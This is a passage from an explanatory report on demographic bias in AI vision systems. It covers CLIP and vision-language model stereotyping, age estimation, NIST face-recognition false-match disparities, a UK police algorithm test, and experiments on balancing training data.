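Children had some of the highest rates of crime labels, apparently because no other label suited them well. When the researchers added the label "child" without changing the model, the share of three- to nine-year-olds given a crime label fell from 35% to about 4%. Anyone who builds a classifier with CLIP can therefore create or remove a large bias just by choosing the labels.

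### What vision-language models infer from a person's appearance

Developers later connected image encoders such as CLIP's to language models to build chatbots that can answer questions about a photograph. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four early ones: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. They used an image generator to create 50 scenes in four versions each, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. The rest of the picture stayed nearly the same, so the design resembles experiments in which researchers change only the name on a CV.

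Twenty scenes were ambiguous about the person's occupation, such as a person in hospital scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. An answer scored +1 if it was the job that more men do, −1 if it was the job that more women do, and 0 if the model refused or gave another answer. If a model answered "doctor" 70% of the time and "nurse" 20% of the time, its average would be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A model without gender bias would have the same average for men and women, whatever that average was. All four models scored significantly higher for men. For example, they tended to label a man with a headset a system administrator and a woman with a headset a receptionist.

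Across five questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor, two of the four models rated white people significantly higher. But none showed a significant racial difference when asked whether someone in an ambiguous scene was a criminal. The crime test had only ten scenes and 60 answers per racial group for each model, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

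Fraser and Kiritchenko also had the models describe the people in these ten scenes and write stories about them. They found clear bias against Black men or women in three scenes. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime or prison, and none did so with the white woman. Three also used crime-related words for the white man, so gender mattered as well as race. In a scene with a ski mask, however, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

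An unbiased story is harder to define. LLaVA wrote that a Black runner grew up in a poor neighbourhood and that a white runner attended a top private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that a story about a real Black person might reasonably mention discrimination. But these models had no information about the people's lives, and repeatedly giving Black characters a background of hardship reproduces a stereotype.

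### Personality traits and stories

Malik and colleagues tested a wider range of judgements on five open models: LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, PaliGemma 2, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. They used 5,010 photographs and asked whether the person in each had any of 100 personality traits, such as "honest" or "cruel", that nobody can tell from a photograph. They worded each question five ways, for a total of about 2.5 million questions per model, and recorded the probability of the answer "Yes".

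The skin tone test used 1,440 photographs, divided equally among the ten Monk tones. For each group, the table shows the share of the 50 negative traits for which the group's average probability of "Yes" was above the overall average in at least one wording.

| Model | Tone 5 | Tone 8 | Tone 9 | Tone 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 2% | 82% | 98% | 92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
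| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| BLIP-2 | 8% | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Malik and colleagues say that more than 80% of negative traits had above-average probabilities for skin tones 8 to 10, but this is not true of BLIP-2 at tone 10. The overall pattern is still striking, though it does not show how large the differences were, because a probability just above average counts the same as one far above it.

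Skin tone also may not have caused the whole pattern. The researchers did not match the photographs or control for facial expression, which could easily affect whether someone seems unfriendly. Their separate test of race used different photographs and gave less consistent results. PaliGemma 2 gave Black people above-average probabilities for 86% of positive traits and only 26% of negative ones, almost the reverse of its results for the darkest skin tones. Differences between the photographs may explain some of this.

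The study's overall bias score needs similar caution. It counts the traits for which at least one wording produces a significant difference between groups, then averages the counts for gender, race, age and skin tone. The models scored between 98 and 100, and Malik and colleagues describe 0 as the unbiased ideal. But each trait has five chances to pass a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the wordings were independent, an unbiased model would score about

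100 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 23.

In reality the wordings are related, so the expected score would be lower, but not 0. Scores near 100 are clear evidence of some difference between groups, but they do not measure its size.

In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) controlled the photographs more carefully and found fewer stereotypes. They used 40 faces of Black and white men and women, all with neutral expressions and the same lighting and background. GPT-4 Turbo and three open models wrote 50 stories about each person's typical day. In all four models, basketball featured more in stories about Black people. No other racial difference in topics, and no gender difference, appeared in all four.

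The researchers also measured how similar the stories were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in all four models, which suggests that the models portrayed women less as individuals. The researchers expected stories about Black people to be more alike too, but in three models they were less alike. Ten faces per group are too few to represent the variety of people in any group, and stories about a typical day are unlikely to mention politics or crime.

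### Recognising skin tone

Researchers also use vision-language models to label skin tone, which would make large audits much cheaper. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested five open models on 7,299 images in six categories from "dark" to "pale". The models chose the correct category between 40% and 49% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. A model that Lu trained on the paper's new dataset reached 74%.

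Lighting caused some of the mistakes. In one example, the models labeled a brown-skinned person dark because the light came from behind, and in another, most of them labeled a tanned person light because of reflections on the face. The scores also depended on word choice, because models had to describe the skin in one word, which Lu then assigned to a category, with "beige" counting as medium and "fair" as light. A model could therefore identify the skin tone correctly and still be marked wrong because of the word it used. About three-quarters of the images were computer-generated, so accuracy on real photographs could differ.

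A newer commercial model did better on an easier version of the task. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, gave GPT-5 mini a picture of the Monk scale together with photographs of 19 people in varying light. It chose the correct band out of three broad ones 81% of the time. The 60 human volunteers averaged 59%, and the best of them scored 72%. The model picked the exact tone out of ten only about 35% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators in Matias and colleagues' study agreed with each other. The volunteers came from a survey at a university in Munich, so the comparison does not show that GPT-5 mini is better than trained annotators.

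Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label 2,515 portraits from three image generators. The prompts described people in 210 occupations as coming from high-income or low-income families. Skin was in the lighter half of the Monk scale in 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones. The average difference between the two groups was about 1.6 tones for OpenAI's generator, 1.5 for Google's and 0.8 for xAI's.

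The differences for OpenAI and Google are larger than GPT-5 mini's average error of 0.9 tones, but its errors could still be systematic. For example, if GPT-5 mini rated skin as darker when someone's clothes looked poor, it would exaggerate the differences. Human labels for a sample of the generated portraits would help to check this.

### Estimating age

Guessing age from a face has become more common because websites and shops must keep minors away from certain products. If the legal age is 18, a shop may ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25, which leaves a margin for error. The serious mistake is to judge a minor to be 25 or older and let them through.

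The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software on millions of official photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, found that the best algorithm's average error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. Accuracy still depended strongly on sex, region of birth, age and image quality, and no algorithm was best for every group. In these tests, errors were almost always higher for female faces.

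The table shows how often selected algorithms made the serious mistake of judging 14- to 17-year-olds to be at least 25, a frequency that average error does not measure. The photographs came from US immigration offices, and the results go up to August 2025.

| Algorithm | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula 000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Yoti 003 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Jumio 000 | 2.1% | 8.8% |
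| Daon 000 | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Most algorithms let more girls through than boys, but the gap varied greatly, and Daon's let more boys through. Idemia's error rate for girls was lower than Jumio's for boys, so the choice of algorithm can affect the error rate more than sex does.

For ethnicity, NIST uses region of birth, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. NIST's *daon_001*, a 2026 report card for one algorithm, compares six regions, including East Africa, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It summarises the differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if the error is the same in every region, even if that error is large. If the average error were two years in four regions and four years in the other two, the usual formula would give about 0.17. The coefficient does not show which regions have the larger errors.

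Results from 2026 suggest that the regional gaps are shrinking. In February, a new algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average errors of any submission for West African women (2.9 years), West African men (2.5 years) and South Asian women (2.5 years), according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics had brought its errors for East African men and women below 3.5 years.

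These are good results for groups that older face-analysis systems often handled badly, but they are average errors for a few new algorithms. Shops and websites may still use older versions. Even a new algorithm with a small average error for West African girls could judge a few 16-year-olds to be 25.

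## False matches in face recognition

Face recognition software compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for NIST, point out that critics had widely cited audits of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, though those audits did not test it. When NIST tested face recognition, it found the largest differences between groups in false matches, where the software mistakes one person for another.

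### From two photographs to a match

To compare two photographs, a face recognition system first finds the face in each. A neural network then converts each face into an embedding that reflects the person's identity. The network has no built-in list of people, so it can process faces that were not in its training data. The system computes a similarity score from the two embeddings and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

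Developers of face recognition software choose their own scales for similarity scores, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to its current results, warns that a score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the photographs show the same person.

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the owner's stored face and the face in front of the camera. A police search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. This difference requires two measures of error:

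- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that wrongly produce a match.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody.

A system can also miss a match by giving two photographs of the same person a score below the threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones.

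### One threshold for everyone

Most systems use the same similarity threshold for everyone, because they usually have no way to adjust it to the person in the photograph. If photographs of different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than those in other groups, that group will have more false matches.

A small difference in average similarity scores can cause a large difference in false match rates. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A threshold of 0.8 is five standard deviations above group A's average and four above group B's. About 1 in 3.5 million comparisons reaches the threshold in group A, compared with 1 in 32,000 in group B. The false match rate is therefore about 110 times as high in group B, although the two curves mostly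 overlap.

Grother and colleagues criticize academic studies that compare groups' missed matches at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold. Fixing the rate hides the difference in false matches that people would experience with a real system.

### Missed matches and exposure

False matches happen mainly because two people's faces are similar, and they occur even with excellent photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Some groups have more false matches, possibly because the training data included too few of their faces.

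Missed matches depend much more on the quality of the photograph. Underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin can cause them. A camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person captures the face at an angle. Ageing also makes two photographs of the same person less alike.

In the 2019 study, missed matches depended partly on how the photographs were taken. In US police mugshots, taken with a standard set-up, Black and white people had the lowest rates of missed matches. In border photographs, taken quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Better lighting and cameras should therefore reduce missed matches, but they would not remove the differences in false matches between groups.

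NIST says that false match rates differ between groups even with good photographs, and that poor photographs can widen or narrow the differences, depending on the algorithm. It was replying to some critics who say its photographs are too good to represent real use.

The harm from each type of error depends on how the system is used. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again. In a criminal investigation, a missed match may help the offender, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

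### Searching a large database

A false match rate that looks negligible for one comparison can cause many errors in a large database. If the rate is *f*, the chance that one comparison avoids a false match is 1 − *f*. For a database of *N* people, a simple model gives the false positive identification rate as

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| False match rate | 1,000 people | 100,000 people | 1 million people |
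|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

In the smaller databases, a false match rate ten times as high leads to about ten times as many false positives. In the database of one million, the increase is less than sevenfold, because the false positive rate is approaching its limit of 100%.

The chance of a false match also depends on who is in the database, because most false matches in NIST's tests are between people of the same sex and region. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then returns somebody about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who is not in it, even though the database holds fewer women.

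NIST warns that some algorithms do not follow this model, which assumes that a search consists of *N* independent comparisons. Some adjust each score using the other scores in the search. Others build an index that lets them skip most comparisons, and their false positive rate may stay the same as the database grows. The only reliable way to find out how such an algorithm behaves is to test its searches directly.

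### NIST's results in 2019 and now

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Some were mugshots, and the rest came from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so the researchers used country of birth for the other photographs.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia had the most false positives, and people from Eastern Europe had the fewest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and Black and Asian people also had raised rates. Women had more false positives than men, but this difference was smaller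 than the difference by race. Children and elderly people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so the higher rates usually found in other algorithms cannot come from the faces alone. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups, which shows that developers can avoid these differences without giving up accuracy.

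NIST continues to test new algorithms, and its current test of searches covers men and women from four regions. The test uses 858,098 application photographs and a database of 727,975 border photographs. In the December 2025 guide, NIST highlights an algorithm with a false positive identification rate about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for East European women. NIST also gives an example in which the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women.

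The thresholds in this test give East European women a false positive rate of 0.2%. Three times that rate is 0.6%, 19 times is 3.8%, or about one search in 26, and 200 times is 40%.

These ratios understate the problem for West African women, because the database contains 10,675 of them and 27,994 East European women. A search for a West African woman therefore has fewer similar people to match by mistake. NIST corrects for this by dividing each group's false positive rate by the number of people from that group in the database. After the correction, the rate for West African women is about 60 times that for East European women in one example and about 4 times in another.

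Age can widen the gap further. In one-to-one comparisons, a recent algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. Its developer or a customer could easily miss this difference if they looked only at the intended overall rate of 3 in 100,000.

NIST concludes that today's leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some demographic groups than others, although some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. It advises customers to learn how their own algorithm behaves and to set the match threshold based on the group with the most false positives.

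### The UK police test

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody photographs. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A search typically starts with an image of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. A trained operator reviews the possible matches, and an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms.

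The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tested the algorithm behind these searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure false positives, it removed the volunteer's own photograph from the database before each search.

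With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. At a threshold of 0.90, it returned no false positives for any group, which removed the gap in false positives between groups. But it found only 86.9% of Black subjects, compared with 91.3% of white and 97.9% of Asian subjects.

At the lower threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The table shows how the rates rose as the threshold fell.

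| Group | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

Darker skin alone cannot explain these results, because Black men had far fewer false positives than Black women and fewer than Asian men. The false positive rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

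The results at 0.80 imply that Black subjects had about 140 times as many false positives as white subjects, but this ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself. This suggests that the white figure comes from a single person. There is still clearly a large gap, since chance would produce one like it less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.70, where false positives are common enough to measure well, the rates were 11.6% for white subjects and 51.0% for Black subjects.

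Real searches could have higher or lower false positive rates. The police database is about 100 times as large as the test database, and under the simple model this would produce many more false positives at the same threshold. The police database probably contains a much smaller share of Black women, which would reduce false positives for them. The test photographs were mostly clear and well posed, unlike many CCTV images.

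In this kind of search, a false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the image. The laboratory therefore examined who appeared as the top wrong candidate when it searched equally often for each group. Without a threshold, 20% of these candidates were Black women and 13% were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, 37% were Black women and 4% were white men, but only about a third of searches returned anybody. The threshold reduced false matches for both groups, but much more for white men. Per 1,000 searches, they fell from about 200 to 126 for Black women and from about 130 to 14 for white men.

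The mix of people searched for also affects the results. The laboratory recalculated the results at 0.70 as if the searches had the same mix of people as police arrests. White men then made up 29% of the top wrong candidates instead of 4%. Black women made up 9%, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests.

### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

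That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 only reduced the share of correct matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%. The loss could be much larger with blurred CCTV images, so the forces' complaint may have been justified. To settle the question, the forces would need to publish how many of the lost matches were correct.

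The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says that at this threshold the algorithm finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the test, it found 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. The police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

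The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only a week before it responded publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

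The software was also old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm has settings at which it searches accurately, with no significant differences between groups. This result is encouraging, but a test can miss small differences, and the result applies only if the police use those settings.

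The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the replacement in early 2026. That November, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that no comprehensive law governs the technology. Earlier that month, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

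Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, raises the same problem. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Essex Police had paused its use after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

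### Wrongful arrests and human error

British police forces made more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is weak evidence that none had happened, since it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

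The Metropolitan Police's live face recognition system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He has taken legal action against the force.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. Face recognition software had matched a poor-quality image from a shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. The police then put his photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. He spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had identified at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match, often without basic checks such as verifying an alibi. These cases show that false matches can lead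 to wrongful arrests, but not how often this happens or how much the risk differs by race.

A line-up is a poor check on a match because the software has already searched a large database for the face most similar to the suspect's. A witness may see the same resemblance even if the match is wrong. An alibi or phone record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

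The reliability of a match also depends on how often the person in the image is in the database. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.80, with the error rates from the UK test. If 900 of them are in the database, the software correctly finds about 895 and returns the wrong person for about 10 of the other 100. If only 100 are in the database, it correctly finds about 99 but returns the wrong person for about 89 of the other 900, so nearly half of the matches are false. By the same calculation, about 1 in 100 matches is false for white women.

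Officers who treat a match as proof can make a serious mistake. Bot Mutiny reports that UK inspectors found some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed more evidence before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred images or images with several faces.

Human review, the main safeguard in the Home Office's account of these searches, is less dependable than that account suggests. Grother and colleagues cite research in which people were often poor at comparing faces, and their accuracy varied with their own race and sex and those of the people in the photographs. Human review matters most when the police use no threshold, because the software then returns a fixed number of candidates even if the right person is not in the database.

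In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2025) argues that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate.

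## What the training data explains

Some face recognition algorithms from Chinese developers make few false matches on East Asian faces, while most other algorithms make many. An obvious explanation is that developers train their systems on the faces they can most easily collect. Researchers have tested such explanations by changing a model's training data and measuring how its bias changes. Too few examples of a group can cause an error gap, and a lopsided pattern in the examples, such as captions that mostly pair "nurse" with women, can cause association bias. In these experiments, balancing the data often reduced bias but rarely removed it.

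### Why under-representation produces errors

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the training examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If 90% of the examples come from group A and 10% from group B, then

average error = 0.9 × error on A + 0.1 × error on B.

Cutting the error on A by 1 point lowers the average error by 0.9 points, while the same cut on B lowers it by only 0.1. Suppose an adjustment would lower the error on A by 1 point but raise the error on B by 5. The average would fall by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so training favours the adjustment. It would do so for any increase on B of less than 9 points.

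This trade-off arises only when the model cannot improve on both groups at once, and a large network can often fit nearly all of its training examples. Under-representation still matters then, because the model is used on people who were not in the training data. If that data includes few examples from group B, it also covers fewer of that group's hairstyles, face shapes and lighting conditions, so the model is more likely to fail on a new example from that group.

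Older face datasets were heavily unbalanced. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience. Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo built FairFace to correct the imbalance. It contains 108,501 photographs, divided roughly equally among seven groups: Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and white. Classifiers trained on it were more accurate on new photographs than those trained on older datasets, and their accuracy varied less between groups.

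A dataset that is balanced by race can contain few people with dark skin. Matias and colleagues ran their skin tone classifier on several widely used face datasets, including FairFace, and found that none had a substantial share of people in the darker half of the Monk scale. On its own test photographs, the classifier picks the exact tone only 43% of the time but comes within one step 87% of the time, so its estimates for single tones are rough. Errors of one step are unlikely to explain a shortage found in every dataset they tested.

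### Training face recognition on one group

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that a balanced training set did not give the most equal results across racial groups, which suggests that under-representation is not the whole explanation for the bias. They built 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, from a collection that labels people as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. They trained the same kind of network on each set, then had it judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each group of test faces.

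| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Caucasian only | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| Indian only | 58.4 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Asian only | 55.7 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.8 |

Even when trained on equal numbers from each group, the network was 9 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. Training only on African faces gave a slightly smaller gap between the best and worst groups, 7.9 points, and a higher average accuracy. Training only on Caucasian faces nearly doubled the gap, to 17.7 points. The composition of the data therefore matters a great deal, but equal numbers don't reliably produce equal accuracy.

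The results for Asian faces are the hardest to explain by the number of training examples. The network trained only on Asian faces did worse on them than the networks trained only on African or Caucasian faces. The same happened in a larger version of the experiment, with 7,000 people per group and results averaged over five training runs. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, so the network may have done worse because it learned from unrepresentative images.

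Accuracy can also be similar across groups but poor for all of them. The most even result came from a training set of 75% Asian and 25% African faces, with accuracy between 70.2% and 72.1% for all four groups. The gap was smaller than with the balanced set mainly because accuracy on Caucasian faces was almost 9 points lower.

Gwilliam and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that a training set with 30% African faces is better than a balanced one with 25%. They measured inequality by the variance of the four accuracies, which fell from 13.5 to 8.2 with the 30% set, but another set with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2. Such large differences between nearly identical mixtures suggest that chance plays a part.

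The number of photographs per person, which a dataset's headcount by race leaves out, also affected accuracy. The researchers started with 10 photographs each of 2,500 people per group. They then added the same number of images to one group, either as five more photographs of each existing person or as new people with 10 photographs each. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison.

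These were research models trained on 90,000 images, and commercial developers can use far more. The test also combined false matches and missed matches into one accuracy figure, so it can't show how training data affects the false match rates that NIST measures.

### How a model can exaggerate its data

A model can produce a stronger stereotype than its training data contains. Suppose a model labels the gender of the person in each of 90 photographs of people cooking, 60 of women and 30 of men. In half of the photographs the gender is easy to see, and the model labels 30 women and 15 men correctly. In the other 45 the person is blurred or turned away, so the best guess is always "woman". In total, the model labels 75 people as women and 15 as men, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the photographs.

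Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, cite an earlier result for imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with actions. The photographs showed women cooking twice as often as men, and models predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

Balancing each label between men and women should remove the reason for such guesses. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on imSitu and on COCO, a collection labelled with everyday objects. The classifiers did not have to predict gender. A second program then predicted whether each picture showed a man or a woman, using only the correct labels or only the classifier's output. Half of its test pictures showed men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the program does better with the classifier's output than with the correct labels, the classifier has added information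 about gender.

A classifier makes mistakes, and random mistakes would make gender harder to guess. To correct the comparison for this, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the classifier's labels. The exaggeration is the difference, in percentage points, between the second and third rows of the table.

| Gender guessed correctly from | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
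|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Classifier's output | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Labels with random errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Exaggeration | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing made the correct labels nearly useless for guessing gender, but gender could still be guessed from the classifiers' output. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that can't be balanced because they haven't been labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children are often in the kitchen and no label records them. The classifier can learn to associate children with cooking. Because children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, it will then predict cooking more often for women.

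The study somewhat overstates how little balancing achieved. In COCO, the success rate with the classifier's output fell by 7 points, which is an improvement even though the exaggeration did not shrink. The comparison also favours the classifier's output, because the second program received the classifier's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels. Scores carry more information, so they could reveal more about gender even without any exaggeration. Balancing COCO also meant discarding almost three-quarters of the images, which made the classifier considerably less accurate.

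### Gender and race in web captions

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and for years nobody had labelled the people in such a collection. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this automatically for a public dataset of about 400 million images. Their software found nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough in the image to classify, and labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as white, four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race to more than half.

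The racial labels are only approximate. In a check of 648 images, the software agreed with human annotators about as well as two humans agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Better software would not help much, because people disagree about the labels too.

Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions included any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men were 57% more common in these images, Black people 51% more common and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more common, while white people were 22% less common. A caption with the word "crime" may describe a victim, a lawyer or a police officer, so these figures do not measure how often the captions call someone a criminal. A model that learns from which words and faces occur together can still pick up an association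 between some groups and crime.

The researchers tested how much of a model's gender bias the captions predict, using 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of women in images whose captions included it, then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. These shares explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the figure was about 64%.

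This is strong evidence that association bias comes largely from how often a word appears with each gender in the training data. The remaining third or so could come from indirect associations, such as two job titles that often occur together, from errors in the automatic labels, or from exaggeration by the model. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line improved the prediction by only one to three points. Too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white to support a conclusion about race.

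### Balancing CLIP's data

If the captions explain so much of the bias, changing them should reduce it. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Google DeepMind tested this by training more than 150 CLIP models. They removed about 10% of the training examples so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation. In a second version, they also balanced words such as "computer" and "briefcase". Otherwise a model might link pilots with men because cockpits are full of machines and machines appear with men in other images.

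The researchers measured two kinds of bias. One was a general tendency to choose "man" over "woman" for pictures with no evidence of either. Balancing reduced it, and the extra words reduced it further. The other was the association between gender and occupation. Balancing reduced that too, but the extra words made the result worse, probably because the selection could no longer satisfy so many conditions at once.

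The general preference for "man" also changed faster than the links between gender and occupation. It largely disappeared when the team switched from the original data to balanced data for only the last 10% of training. The occupational links depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came early or late. A developer who adds a little balanced data at the end may therefore fix the preference for "man" but leave most of the occupational bias.

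In the largest experiment, the team trained a newer relative of CLIP on 10 billion examples. They showed it pictures of a random man and a random woman and asked which picture showed, for example, the nurse. The table gives the difference between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference, on three sets of test pictures.

| Training data | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
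|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 points | 38.2 points | 28.4 points |
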